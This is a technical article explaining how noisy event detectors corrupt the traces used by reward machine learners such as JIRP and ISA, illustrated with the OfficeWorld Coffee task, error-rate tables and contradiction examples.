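# How noisy event labels break reward machine learners that must fit every trace

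## Reward machines, event detectors and learners that must fit every trace

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by having it act in an environment and giving it a numerical reward when it does well. In the textbook form, the reward depends only on the present situation and the action taken there. In many tasks, it also depends on what happened earlier. For example, a robot that must fetch coffee and bring it to an office earns its reward at the office only if it stopped at the coffee machine first, and its position at the office doesn't show whether it did. A reward machine is a small finite automaton that provides the missing memory. It reads a sequence of detected events, tracks how far the task has progressed, and outputs the reward.

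Engineers can write reward machines by hand. Since about 2019, researchers have also built programs that learn them from the agent's own episodes, and many of these programs look for the smallest machine that agrees with every episode. This requirement is reasonable when event detection is flawless, and convergence proofs support it in that case. Real detectors, such as an image classifier connected to a camera, sometimes report false events and miss real ones, so a learner that must fit every episode has to fit these errors too.

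### The Coffee task

Much of the research uses OfficeWorld, a simulated grid of 12 by 9 cells with walls between the rooms. The agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. Two cells hold coffee machines, one holds mail, one is the office, four are marked with the letters A to D, and six hold decorations that break if the agent steps on them. In the Coffee task, the agent must visit a coffee machine and then the office. Success earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Breaking a decoration also ends the episode but earns no reward.

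A task is defined over yes-or-no events called propositions, such as "coffee collected". OfficeWorld has eight. An event detector reports whether one proposition holds at a given step. Together, the detectors form the labelling function, which maps each move to the set of propositions reported true, called the step's label. Eight propositions allow 256 different labels, but on most steps the agent stands on an ordinary floor cell and the label is empty. In the simulator, the labelling function is a lookup, so a move into cell (3, 6), which has a coffee machine, always gives the label {coffee}. A trace is the sequence of labels from one episode, together with its rewards or its outcome.

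*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward machine by seven items. Two of them are a finite set of states and a set of propositions. A state-transition function takes the current state and a label and returns the next state, and a reward-transition function assigns a number to each move between states. The other three items are an initial state, an accepting state for a completed task, and a rejecting state for a failure from which the agent cannot recover.

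For the Coffee task, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, give a smallest machine with four states. They call it a subgoal automaton, a close relative of the reward machine that leaves the rewards implicit. With the rewards written in, it looks like this:

| Current state | Condition on the label | Next state | Reward |
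|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (no coffee yet) | coffee and not office | u1 | 0 |
| u0 | coffee and office | accept | 1 |
| u0 | decoration and not coffee | reject | 0 |
| u1 (has coffee) | office | accept | 1 |
| u1 | decoration and not office | reject | 0 |

If no condition holds, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. The row for coffee and office together covers grids in which both occupy the same cell. The "not" clauses keep the machine deterministic, since two edges that lead from one state to different states must never both apply.

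Now suppose the agent starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and walks down two cells to the office.

| Cell | Label | State after reading the label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | {} | u0 | none yet |
| (3, 6) | {coffee} | u1 | 0 |
| (4, 6) | {} | u1 | 0 |
| (4, 5) | {} | u1 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | {office} | accept | 1 |

The agent visits cell (4, 6) twice, and its best next move is left the first time and down the second. To distinguish the two visits, it needs to know the machine state as well as its position. Given both, the reward no longer depends on earlier history, so standard reinforcement-learning algorithms apply again.

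### What it means to fit a trace

There are three types of trace. In a goal trace, the agent has completed the task. In a dead-end trace, it has failed beyond recovery, here by breaking a decoration. An incomplete trace stops before either has happened. The learner gets the trace's type from the environment, not from the event labels, through one signal for whether the episode has ended and another for whether the agent has reached the goal. A detector can therefore be wrong about the coffee in an episode whose outcome is recorded correctly.

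The two learners most relevant to what follows define agreement with a trace differently. ISA, by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, compares outcomes. A valid machine must finish in the accepting state on a goal trace, in the rejecting state on a dead-end trace, and in neither on an incomplete trace. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) introduced JIRP, which compares rewards step by step. Each JIRP trace is a pair (λ, ρ), where λ is the sequence of labels and ρ the sequence of rewards that came with them, and a machine H agrees with the trace only if H(λ) = ρ.

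Suppose a faulty machine jumps to the accepting state as soon as it reads {coffee}. On a trace of coffee followed by office, it meets ISA's condition, because the accepting state has no exits and the machine is still there at the end. ISA needs another trace, an incomplete one containing only coffee, to rule the machine out. JIRP rejects it on the first trace alone, because a JIRP trace constrains the machine at every step. The environment gave rewards of 0 and then 1, and the machine outputs its 1 a step too early. However, when all rewards are 0 or 1, JIRP receives only zeros for both a broken decoration and an unfinished walk, whereas ISA stores them as different kinds of example.

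The learning task is broadly the same for both. Given a finite set of traces, called the sample, the program must construct a machine that agrees with every trace and has as few states as possible. I will call agreement with every trace exact consistency, and a consistent machine with the fewest states a minimal machine.

Three traces are enough to show how this produces a state with a meaning. Ignoring empty labels, they are coffee then office (goal), coffee alone (incomplete) and office alone (incomplete). If u0 were the only state besides accept and reject, ISA's condition would require {coffee} and {office} each to leave the machine in u0, because each label alone forms an incomplete trace. Coffee followed by office would then also end in u0, and the machine would not accept the goal trace. Every consistent machine therefore needs another state, which records that the agent has the coffee.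 JIRP also needs a second state, because a one-state machine gives a fixed reward for each label, and these traces require rewards of both 1 and 0 for {office}.

### The counterexample loop

Neither program waits for a complete set of traces before it starts learning. Each alternates between training the agent with its current machine and repairing the machine:

1. The agent runs an episode, using the current machine as its memory, and improves its policy (its rule for choosing actions) as it goes.
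2. The program compares the machine's output with what the environment returned.
3. If they disagree, the trace is a counterexample, and the program adds it to the sample.
4. A solver constructs a new minimal machine that agrees with the whole sample.
5. The program restarts the policy for the new machine, and the agent carries on.

The restart is necessary because the policy is tied to the machine's states. Q-learning for reward machines, the basic training method, keeps a separate table of estimated future rewards for each state. A new machine has different states, so the old tables may no longer apply. Basic JIRP re-initialises them all, while a refined version copies a table across when a state in the new machine is equivalent to one in the old. ISA also discards all its tables when it uses this training method. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested an alternative that learns a separate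 small policy for each condition on an edge, such as "reach the office", and keeps these policies when the machine changes. In a single run on the Coffee task, that agent recovered quickly after relearning, while the agent that had discarded its tables needed more episodes.

ISA and JIRP also check the machine at different times. ISA checks it after every step. If the machine has entered the accepting or rejecting state while the episode is still running, ISA ends the episode, stores the labels so far as an incomplete trace, and relearns immediately. Basic JIRP checks at the end of each episode. The refined version collects counterexamples and relearns at fixed intervals, which were every 30 episodes in the office experiments.

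### How JIRP and ISA find a machine

JIRP uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. For a sample X and a number k, JIRP builds a formula that has a solution exactly when some reward machine with k states agrees with all of X. A solution gives the machine's transitions and rewards. JIRP starts at k = 1 and raises k by one until the solver finds a solution. The resulting machine is minimal because every smaller k has already failed.

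This search is hard in the worst case because deciding whether a consistent machine with at most k states exists is NP-complete. For their 2019 experiments, Xu and colleagues replaced the SAT search with a faster method adapted from an algorithm called RPNI. It starts with a tree-shaped machine that reproduces the sample exactly, then merges states as long as the result still agrees with every trace. This method does not guarantee a minimal machine, and Xu and colleagues note that their convergence guarantee does not hold for it.

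ISA expresses the problem in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a program's solutions are sets of facts. Each trace becomes a list of facts about which proposition held at which step. A fixed set of rules moves the machine through the trace and derives "accept" or "reject" from its final state. Only the edges are unknown. ILASP, a system that learns logic programs from examples, must choose edges so that every goal trace yields only "accept", every dead-end trace yields only "reject", and every incomplete trace yields neither. The original ISA cannot ignore an example. Parac and colleagues, whose learner PROB-IRM can leave examples unexplained at a finite penalty, would describe ISA's examples as having an infinite penalty.

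ILASP works with a fixed set of states, so ISA finds the smallest number of states by running ILASP in a loop. ISA begins with the initial, accepting and rejecting states. Whenever ILASP finds that no choice of edges satisfies all the examples, ISA adds one state and tries again. The resulting machine has the fewest states possible for a given limit on the number of parallel edges between two states, which was one in the published experiments.

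The early learner in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, does not require exact consistency. It runs a local search over machines up to a fixed size and picks one that scores well at predicting which labels can come next.

### Why exact, and why minimal

The main attraction is convergence. Xu and colleagues prove that, given long enough episodes, JIRP will with probability 1 eventually learn a machine equivalent to the true one on every label sequence that can occur in the environment, and that the agent's policy then converges to an optimal one. They call minimality crucial to this result. If the labels are perfect, the true machine agrees with every trace the agent will ever record, so the smallest consistent machine can never have more states than the true one. This leaves a finite number of candidates, and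 each counterexample permanently eliminates the current one.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove a similar theorem for ISA, which must stop relearning after finitely many rounds if the target machine is in the space of machines it searches. Because that space is finite, endless relearning would eventually return to an earlier machine. But that machine had failed on a trace that was then added to the sample. Every machine learned afterwards must fit that trace, so the earlier machine cannot be learned again.

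These results hold in the limit, under conditions far from practice. The JIRP theorem requires episodes of at least 2^(m+1) × (n+1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and n the number of states in the true machine. For a 108-cell grid and a four-state machine, this is about 3 × 10^33 steps, while the office experiments used 1,000. Episodes of that length are sufficient but not necessary, and the programs do work on clean labels. The RPNI version of JIRP reached an optimal policy in the office scenario within 150,000 training steps, while two baselines without a learned machine reached 60% of the optimal reward in 200,000. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that agents with learned machines performed close to agents with handcrafted ones, except on tasks where the learner ran out of time.

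Fitting every trace also keeps a learner from ignoring a valid trace merely because it is rare, as Parac and colleagues point out. In the Coffee task, the direct edge from u0 to the accepting state exists only for grids where the coffee machine and the office share a cell. The randomly generated grids may not include one, but if they do, a single successful episode there forces the learner to add the edge. A learner that discounted unusual traces might leave it out.

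Small machines are also easier to read. In the four-state Coffee machine, a person can see what each state stands for and check it against the task. But minimality has a drawback even with perfect labels. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show a grid in which the agent cannot reach the office without first passing the coffee machine. From that grid alone, the smallest consistent machine leaves out the coffee and accepts on reaching the office. They addressed this by training on 50 random grids at once to make the experience more varied.

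On the Coffee task, ISA needed an average of only 8.7 traces to learn its final machine (2.4 goal, 3.0 dead-end and 3.2 incomplete). With so few traces, and a machine that must fit all of them, a single trace can determine the machine's structure. This lets ISA learn from little data when the labels are clean, but it also means that a detector error in one trace could change the machine it learns.

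### The assumption of perfect labels

All of these guarantees depend on the labelling function being correct. ISA explicitly assumes that the history of labels in an episode is enough to determine whether the episode has ended and whether it ended in success. JIRP builds the assumption into its problem definition, in which the true reward machine reads the same labels as the learner and reproduces every reward from them. Without a correct labelling function, the minimality argument fails, because the true machine may disagree with some of the recorded traces, and the smallest consistent machine may then be larger than the true one.

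Even the guarantee of equivalence to the true machine covers only label sequences that can occur. Given the label {coffee, decoration} in u0, the Coffee machine of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues moves to u1, as though the agent had safely picked up the coffee, while the version that Parac and colleagues use moves to the rejecting state. With perfect detectors both machines are right, because no cell contains both objects and the label never appears. But a single false alarm from the decoration detector while the agent is in the coffee machine's cell produces the label.

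Parac and colleagues observe that most methods for learning reward machines assume a perfect labelling function. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also call reliance on a predefined labelling function a critical bottleneck in existing work, and cite only a few recent efforts that allow for noisy labels.

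## How a small detector error rate corrupts most traces

One detector error anywhere in a 500-step episode gives an exact-consistency learner a false label that it must fit. Even a detector that is right on more than 99.5% of steps can therefore corrupt most traces of that length. The share of corrupted traces depends on episode length and on whether errors occur at random or recur in the same places.

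### Random errors, misread places and trained classifiers

In the simplest noise model, each detector has a fixed chance of error at every step, whatever it reported earlier. An agent that returns to a misread cell gets a new reading, which will probably be right. Parac and colleagues use simulated sensors with fixed error rates of this kind in their main experiments.

Other detectors misread particular places. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that must dig at a square with gold and then go to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from fool's gold. The robot has a separate probability of gold for each square, such as 0.6 or 0.3. A square of fool's gold that looks like gold on one visit will probably look like gold on the next, so going back doesn't help.

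This difference affects how much an agent should trust repeated readings. Parac and colleagues describe a case where the agent steps onto a coffee machine's cell and then twice fails to move off it. The detector fires all three times, and each firing alone makes it 65% likely that the agent has the coffee. Their method treats the readings as independent evidence, so the agent's belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. With random errors, three firings would justify at least that much confidence. If the detector always misreads that cell, the second and third firings add no information, and the belief should stay at 0.65. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that it had little effect in their experiments, but most of those experiments used random errors, for which the problem matters least.

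In one test, the same researchers replaced the simulated sensors with trained linear classifiers, which produced both false alarms and misses. They trained the classifiers on observations and correct labels from 1,000 random episodes. They report each classifier's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its firings that are right) and recall (the share of real events it detects). Over ten runs, the average was 0.95 for mail, 0.94 for coffee, between 0.84 and 0.92 for the four letters, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. The worst decoration classifier scored 0.40. The errors probably recurred at the same cells, since the OfficeWorld agent observes only its position and a classifier with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input.

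An F1 score ignores the steps on which the detector correctly reported nothing, so a detector can have a poor F1 score even if it is wrong on few steps. If the agent is at the office on one step in 108, an F1 score of 0.72 means the detector is wrong on between 0.4% and 0.7% of all steps, depending on the mix of false alarms and misses. This range is calculated from the definition of F1, not measured in the paper.

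Noise in the agent's movements is different from noise in the labels. In JIRP's office experiments, Xu and colleagues let the robot slip to each side with a probability of 5%, but the labels remained correct because the labelling function reads the cell that the robot actually reaches.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the sensor posterior

Two numbers describe a detector with random errors. Its sensitivity is the probability that it fires when the event is present, and its specificity is the probability that it stays silent when the event is absent. Neither number answers the question that matters to a learner reading a trace, which is how likely the event is, given that the detector fired. That probability is the sensor posterior, and it also depends on the prior, meaning how often the event occurs at all. By Bayes' rule:

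posterior = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior))

Parac and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the Coffee task. Two of the 108 cells hold coffee machines, so they set the prior at 2/108, and they give the detector a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. When the detector reports a coffee machine, the posterior probability that one is there is only 0.65.

In 10,800 steps spread evenly over the grid, the agent is at a coffee machine on 200, and the detector fires on 198 of those. It also fires on 1% of the other 10,600 steps, which makes 106 false alarms. So 198 of its 304 firings, or 65%, are correct. The detector is much more reliable when it doesn't fire, since the chance that the agent is at a coffee machine is then about 0.02%.

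PROB-IRM can take the 0.65 into account. ISA, as Parac and colleagues ran it, works directly from the sensor's output, so it treats every firing as correct.

### The error rate behind "80% confidence"

Parac and colleagues run their main experiments at three noise levels, which they call sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. They use the term loosely. They describe the level as the probability of correct detection and call 0.8 a "20% error rate", but in the next sentence they say that they chose sensitivity and specificity so that the posterior probabilities would equal these values.

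These readings imply very different probabilities. If the coffee detector were wrong on 20% of steps, its posterior would be about 0.07, and nearly all its firings would be false. Another experiment, run at 80% confidence, supports the reading as a posterior. In it, an event counted as real only if its probability exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, while 0.9 rejected every event, as expected if each firing gives a probability of 0.8. If the probability were 0.07, the 0.7 threshold would have rejected every coffee event too.

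The paper reports the confidence levels but not the sensitivity and specificity behind them. They can be recovered by running Bayes' rule backwards, in a calculation that is not the authors' own. Let e be the chance of error per step, the same for false alarms and misses, and let q be the posterior. With the coffee prior of 2/108, there are 53 steps without coffee for each step with it, and the rule becomes:

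e = 1 / (1 + 53 × q / (1 − q))

A posterior of 0.9 requires a per-step error rate of 1 in 478, or about 0.21%, and a posterior of 0.8 requires 1 in 213, or about 0.47%. The paper's "20% error" therefore means that 20% of the detector's firings are false, although the detector is wrong on less than half a percent of steps.

These rates are based on the paper's wording, not its released code, and they depend on the prior. Parac and colleagues say they estimated priors from how often each event occurred, which may differ from the event's share of cells. If coffee were present on 5% of steps, a posterior of 0.8 would require an error rate of 1.3%. For an event with a single cell, such as the office, using the share of cells as the prior lowers the required error rate to 0.23%.

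### From one step to a whole trace

If errors are independent, a detector makes none in T steps with probability (1 − e)^T. The table applies this formula to a single coffee detector, using the derived error rates and the 1% rate from the worked example.

| Steps in the episode | Clean traces at 1% error (posterior 0.65) | Clean traces at 0.47% error (posterior 0.8) | Clean traces at 0.21% error (posterior 0.9) |
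|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 62% | 81% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.9% | 12% |

Parac and colleagues stopped episodes at 500 steps in the Coffee task. About 65% of traces that reach this limit contain an error at the milder noise level, and about 90% do at the harsher one. Most traces can contain an error even when 90% of the detector's firings are correct, because over 500 steps spread evenly across the grid, the detector fires about ten times, and on average one of those firings is false.

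Nearly all the errors are false alarms, because the agent is rarely at a coffee machine and a detector can miss an event only when one is present. If the simulated sensors never missed an event, the shares of 500-step traces with no label errors would barely change.

The table doesn't apply to detectors that always err in the same places. If a detector always falsely reports coffee in one cell, a trace is corrupt if and only if it crosses that cell. Length then matters only because a longer walk visits more cells.

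The true machine can still fit some corrupt traces. In the Coffee task, a false coffee alarm has no effect if the agent already has the coffee, because the true machine stays in u1 either way. The share of clean traces is therefore a lower limit on the share that the true machine can fit.

The learner has to fit every trace in its sample. ISA needed about nine traces on clean labels. If each were 100 steps long, the chance that the coffee detector made no errors in any of them would be only 15% at a posterior of 0.9, and 1.4% at 0.8.

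### Compression removes the silence and keeps the alarms

Learners seldom work on the raw label sequence. Following earlier work such as ISA, Parac and colleagues first delete all empty labels and then merge identical adjacent labels. With perfect detectors, this loses nothing in a task such as Coffee, because empty labels and repeats don't change the machine's state. It also gives the solver far fewer steps to process.

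When detectors are noisy, compression can raise the proportion of wrong labels in a trace. Suppose that in a 500-step episode the coffee detector raises one false alarm, and the agent later crosses the office once without ever finding the coffee. The raw trace has 498 correct empty labels, one false {coffee} and one correct {office}, so 1 label in 500 is wrong. Compression drops the empty labels and leaves {coffee}, {office}. Half of these labels are wrong, and the sequence is the same as that of a successful delivery.

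Deleting the empty labels also removes useful evidence. A single coffee report among hundreds of empty labels could be a false alarm, and a learner that knew how many labels were empty could estimate how many false alarms to expect. The compressed trace omits that count, so the report looks the same as any other.

A false alarm can also prevent two identical labels from merging. If the agent passes the mail room twice, the two {mail} labels normally become one. With a false coffee alarm between the visits, the compressed trace is {mail}, {coffee}, {mail}, two labels longer than the correct one. PROB-IRM can copy this error into further examples, because it also turns the beginnings of compressed goal and dead-end traces into incomplete examples.

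Compression removes some errors. A false coffee alarm disappears if the next non-empty label is a genuine {coffee}. If the detector misses one of two consecutive readings at the coffee machine, the other reading still puts {coffee} in the trace. But if the detector misses the agent's only visit, the trace loses the event and has no gap to show it. A successful delivery then becomes the single label {office}.

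### Better policies produce cleaner traces

The 500-step figures apply to an agent that wanders until the step limit. Early in training, many episodes end sooner because the agent breaks a decoration. Later, a good policy goes almost directly to the coffee machine and then to the office. If that takes 20 steps, 91% of traces contain no coffee errors even at the harsher noise level. Individual firings also become more reliable because the agent spends a larger share of its steps at the coffee machine. With one coffee step in 20, a detector with a nominal posterior of 0.8 is right about 92% of the times it fires.

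A learner in the counterexample loop benefits from this improvement late, because it builds its first machines from the long traces of an untrained agent. The agent may also wander again each time the policy restarts after relearning, which makes its traces longer and noisier.

JIRP may not benefit at all. In the pseudocode of Xu and colleagues, every episode runs for a fixed number of steps, regardless of whether the agent has finished the task. With the 1,000 steps of their office experiments, one coffee detector would leave 12% of traces clean at a posterior of 0.9 and 0.9% at 0.8, however good the policy. (Their own experiments had perfect labels, so they did not encounter this.)

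The loop also selects for traces with errors. A clean trace cannot contradict the true machine, so once a learner has found that machine, every further counterexample must contain a detector error, even if most traces are clean by then. An exact-consistency learner then discards the correct machine to fit the faulty trace.

### Longer tasks

Tasks with more stages need longer episodes and usually rely on more detectors. Parac and colleagues tested how task length affects PROB-IRM using VisitABCD, a task in which the agent must visit marked locations in order. They set the sensors to 80% confidence and varied the number of locations. Agents performed well on sequences of up to three locations, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five.

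They attribute the decline to a shortage of clean goal traces, since the probability of getting one falls exponentially as the task gets longer. The calculation above is consistent with this. Each letter occupies one cell, so a posterior of 0.8 corresponds to an error rate of 0.23% per step. Episodes in the four-location task could last 1,000 steps. At that length, one such detector would leave about 10% of traces clean, and four independent detectors would leave about 0.01%.

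However, the test measured the agents' returns, not the share of clean traces, and longer sequences are harder for other reasons. An untrained agent is less likely to complete five visits in order by chance, and the solver must find a larger machine. The main experiments provide a partial control. PROB-IRM consistently solved the four-location task with perfect sensors and at 90% confidence, and its decline at 80% came from one difficult run, so noise is a likely cause at four locations. The paper reports no comparison with perfect sensors for five locations, so the task's difficulty may explain part of the sharp drop there.

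The test did not include ISA, which cannot set corrupt examples aside.

### Episodes long enough to expose a wrong machine

Short episodes keep traces clean, but JIRP's convergence guarantee requires long ones. A wrong reward machine may give the same rewards as the true one on every short trace, so episodes must be long enough for their rewards to differ. Xu and colleagues' proof requires episodes of about 3 × 10^33 steps for the Coffee grid, and no detector with a realistic error rate would produce a clean trace of that length.

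*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the figure is so large and gives a much smaller one. The older proof uses a deterministic automaton that tracks which label sequences the environment can produce. Different moves can give the same label, so the automaton may have to track sets of possible environment states. For an environment with m states, it may therefore need up to 2^m states.

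The newer argument avoids these subsets. It considers the shortest possible label sequence on which the learner's machine and the true machine give different rewards, along with a path that produces it. Each step of that path has an environment state and a state for each machine. If the same three states occurred together twice, one could cut out everything between the two occurrences. The remaining path would still be possible, and the machines would still disagree on its last label. This contradicts the choice of the shortest sequence, so no combination can repeat. The sequence is therefore no longer than the product of the number of environment states and the numbers of states in the two machines.

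Corazza and colleagues prove their main theorem for automata that track a hidden change in how the environment behaves, but they show that the argument also applies to reward machines. They credit Neider and colleagues with an earlier bound of the same form.

For 108 cells and two four-state machines, the product is 1,728 steps, close to the 1,000 steps that Xu and colleagues used in practice. With one noisy coffee detector, 2.7% of traces this long would be free of label errors at a posterior of 0.9, and 0.03% at 0.8.

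The bound is a worst case. In the Coffee task, the agent can expose many wrong machines in a few dozen steps by walking to the office without coffee, or to the coffee machine and then the office. The figure of 1,728 steps holds only if the learner's machine has at most four states, which is certain only when the labels are perfect. If the learner adds states to account for false alarms, the bound grows in proportion, reaching 4,320 steps for a ten-state machine.

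## Contradictory traces and the case where no machine fits

A learner can often fit a corrupt trace by adding states to its machine. But if two traces have the same labels and different outcomes, no machine can fit both, however many states it has.

A deterministic machine always starts in u0, and each later state depends only on the previous state and the label it reads. It therefore ends in the same state whenever it reads the same sequence of labels. If a goal trace and an incomplete trace have the same sequence, that state would have to be both accepting and non-accepting, so no deterministic machine of any size can fit both traces.

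Two traces can contradict each other without being identical. JIRP compares rewards at every step, so two traces contradict each other if their labels match up to the step where their rewards differ. In ISA, the accepting state has no exits, so a goal trace also contradicts any longer trace that starts with the same labels but doesn't end in success.

For JIRP, only clashes of this kind can rule out every machine. If a sample has none, a tree-shaped machine with one state for each distinct beginning of a trace will reproduce all the rewards, though it may need to be large.

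### Two contradictions in the Coffee task

A single false alarm or a single miss can produce a contradiction. The table shows the compressed traces, with empty and repeated labels removed.

| What the agent did | Detector error | Labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected coffee and delivered it | none | {coffee}, {office} | goal |
| Visited the office without coffee | false coffee alarm on the way | {coffee}, {office} | incomplete |
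| Collected coffee and delivered it | missed the coffee | {office} | goal |
| Visited the office without coffee | none | {office} | incomplete |

All four outcomes are correct.

ISA cannot keep the false alarm out of its sample. Once the sample contains a clean delivery, every machine ISA learns must accept {coffee}, {office}. If a false alarm later produces the same labels without a delivery, the machine accepts them too, so the trace is a counterexample and ISA stores it. The same is true of any contradictory pair, because a machine that fits one trace must predict the other wrongly.

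A missed event has the same effect. If the sample already contains an incomplete {office} trace, the contradiction is immediate. Otherwise, ISA learns a machine that accepts {office} alone, and the contradiction appears the next time the agent visits the office without coffee.

False decoration alarms affect the two learners differently. Suppose one episode ends when the agent breaks a decoration, and another continues after a false alarm. ISA would need {decoration} to lead to the rejecting state in the first episode but not in the second. JIRP receives a reward of 0 in both, so these two labels alone cause no contradiction.

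Compression makes contradictions more likely. In raw traces, a real coffee reading 12 steps before the office and a false one 15 steps before it give different sequences, and a machine with enough states could separate them by counting empty labels. Compression removes those labels, so both traces become {coffee}, {office}. Unrelated events can also make traces differ, so {mail}, {coffee}, {office} doesn't contradict {coffee}, {office}. When the sequences differ, the learner can still find a machine, though it may have more states than the task needs.

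### How quickly a contradiction appears

ISA doesn't learn its first machine until the agent has reached the goal once, so suppose the sample already contains the correctly labelled trace {coffee}, {office}. A single episode then creates a contradiction if the agent reaches the office without coffee after at least one false detection of coffee.

Suppose the agent takes 20 steps before stepping onto the office in each such episode, the detector errs independently with probability e at each step, and the traces contain no events besides coffee and office. Several false alarms in one episode merge into a single {coffee}, so their number doesn't matter. After N such episodes, the probability of at least one contradiction is 1 − (1 − e)^(20N). The table uses the three error rates from the previous section.

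| Office visits without coffee (N) | 1% error | 0.47% error | 0.21% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 63% | 38% | 19% |
| 10 | 87% | 61% | 34% |
| 25 | 99% | 90% | 65% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99% | 88% |

If only one episode in ten includes such a visit, reaching these probabilities takes about ten times as many episodes. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained their OfficeWorld agents for 10,000 episodes. Over that many episodes, the probability would exceed 98% at all three error rates even if only one episode in a hundred included such a visit.

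Misses build up more slowly than false alarms, but they continue as the policy improves. A trained agent rarely goes to the office without coffee, so false alarms produce few contradictions, but a miss can still occur on any delivery. An agent that spends one step at the coffee machine loses its coffee label with probability e, the error rate. At e = 0.47%, the chance of at least one miss in 200 deliveries is 61%.

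These figures are for random errors, not for detectors that always misread the same places.

### A ten-cell office with a reward that no machine can encode

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) extends JIRP to uncertain labels. The agent keeps a probability for each event in each cell and labels the cell with every event whose probability is at least 0.5. The learner uses these labels until the probabilities have changed enough to replace them. Until then, a wrong label appears on every visit to the cell.

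They illustrate the problem with an office of ten cells, where s14 means row 1, column 4:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | coffee | | | |
| Row 2 | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

The agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without entering an obstacle cell. Suppose the map is correct except for a false obstacle at s14. Two routes to the office then look the same:

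| Route | Labels | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| s11, s12, s13, s14, s24 | {}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office} | 1 |
| s11, s12, s13, s23, s24 | {}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office} | 0 |

The obstacle is false on the upper route and real on the lower one. The two routes have the same labels at every step, so no reward machine can encode the reward under this map.

Verginis and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different losing route, which passes through both obstacles. Its labels match those of the successful route only after compression. The labels of the route through s23 alone match without compression, so the result also holds for raw traces.

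The solver may not fail straight away. It fits only the recorded traces, and some machine may still fit them all until the agent has taken both routes. When no machine can encode the reward, the solver can therefore return a series of larger machines before both traces are in the sample and it finds none.

### Why some fixed errors leave a consistent machine

Verginis and colleagues also give an example of a harmless error. They change the task to bringing either coffee or water to the office, and the sensor reports the water at s14 as coffee. A machine much like the one for the original task still produces the right rewards. The error confuses two events that the task treats alike, so it doesn't give a successful route the same labels as a failed one. But a machine that has learned only about coffee could fail in a building with water but no coffee.

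In this grid, a single false obstacle label can make the reward unencodable, but an error in the coffee label cannot. To get from the first column to the office, the agent must cross the second column, which contains only the coffee machine and an obstacle, so every route that avoids obstacles passes the coffee machine. A machine that ignores the coffee label and rewards the agent for reaching the office without touching an obstacle would therefore fit every trace.

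Verginis and colleagues note that it isn't straightforward to derive conditions for when a suitable machine exists under a wrong map. The impossibility proof suggests an exact but abstract condition, which is that a machine exists if and only if no two possible routes have the same labels and different rewards. The proof itself establishes the "only if" part. For the "if" part, one can build a machine that tracks every combination of cell and true machine state compatible with the labels so far. If the condition holds, all these combinations give the same next reward. With ten cells and a four-state true machine, there are 40 combinations and at most 2^40 sets of them, so the machine is finite but can be far larger than the true one.

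### What the learners do with a contradictory sample

On a contradictory sample, JIRP's SAT formula is unsatisfiable for every number of states. The search that Xu and colleagues describe stops only when it finds a machine, so it would never end. The faster RPNI version would fail at the start, because no tree can reproduce the whole sample.

Verginis and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest limiting both the number of states and the number of episodes that supply counterexamples. In their experiments on house floor plans, they allowed four states and 20 traces. If the search passed the state limit, training continued with the last valid machine. Their program also discards the whole sample when its estimates of the labels change significantly, which removes contradictions from the old map. However, choosing a state limit requires knowing roughly how many states the task needs.

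ISA relies on ILASP, which does detect when a task has no solution. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) defines a program's score as its length plus the penalties of all the examples it fails to cover. A program counts as a solution only if its score is finite. If two examples with infinite penalties contradict each other, every program has an infinite score, so the task is unsatisfiable by definition. The ILASP manual, *Specifying a Learning Task*, likewise requires a solution to cover every example when noise is ignored. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) proves that two later versions of ILASP always find an optimal solution if at least one solution exists.

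ILASP can cover opposite examples in some other problems. For instance, it can learn that a coin may land on heads or tails, using a program with a separate answer set for each result. ISA's encoding doesn't allow this, because its rules derive a single result from each sequence of labels.

When no machine fits the traces, ISA adds a state and tries again. This is the right response if the machine is too small, but on a contradictory sample ISA repeats it forever. The pseudocode by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues sets no limit on the number of states, though in their experiments a two-hour limit on each learning task would have stopped the search.

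PROB-IRM can ignore one of the two traces. Its penalty for ignoring a trace is roughly proportional to the trace's share of the examples of its type. If {coffee}, {office} accounts for half of the goal examples but only 2% of the incomplete ones, ignoring the incomplete version carries a much smaller penalty, and the learner can keep the correct machine. PROB-IRM also allows up to ten states from the start, whereas ISA adds them gradually. Because the penalties are finite, ILASP could always ignore traces that don't fit instead of reporting failure, so a search that added states only after a failure would stop too early.

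A program could also check for contradictions before searching, just by sorting the traces by their labels and comparing neighbours. If JIRP's sample passed this check, the search would be certain to end, because the tree-shaped machine needs at most one more state than the sample has labels. The published pseudocode for JIRP and ISA doesn't include such a check.
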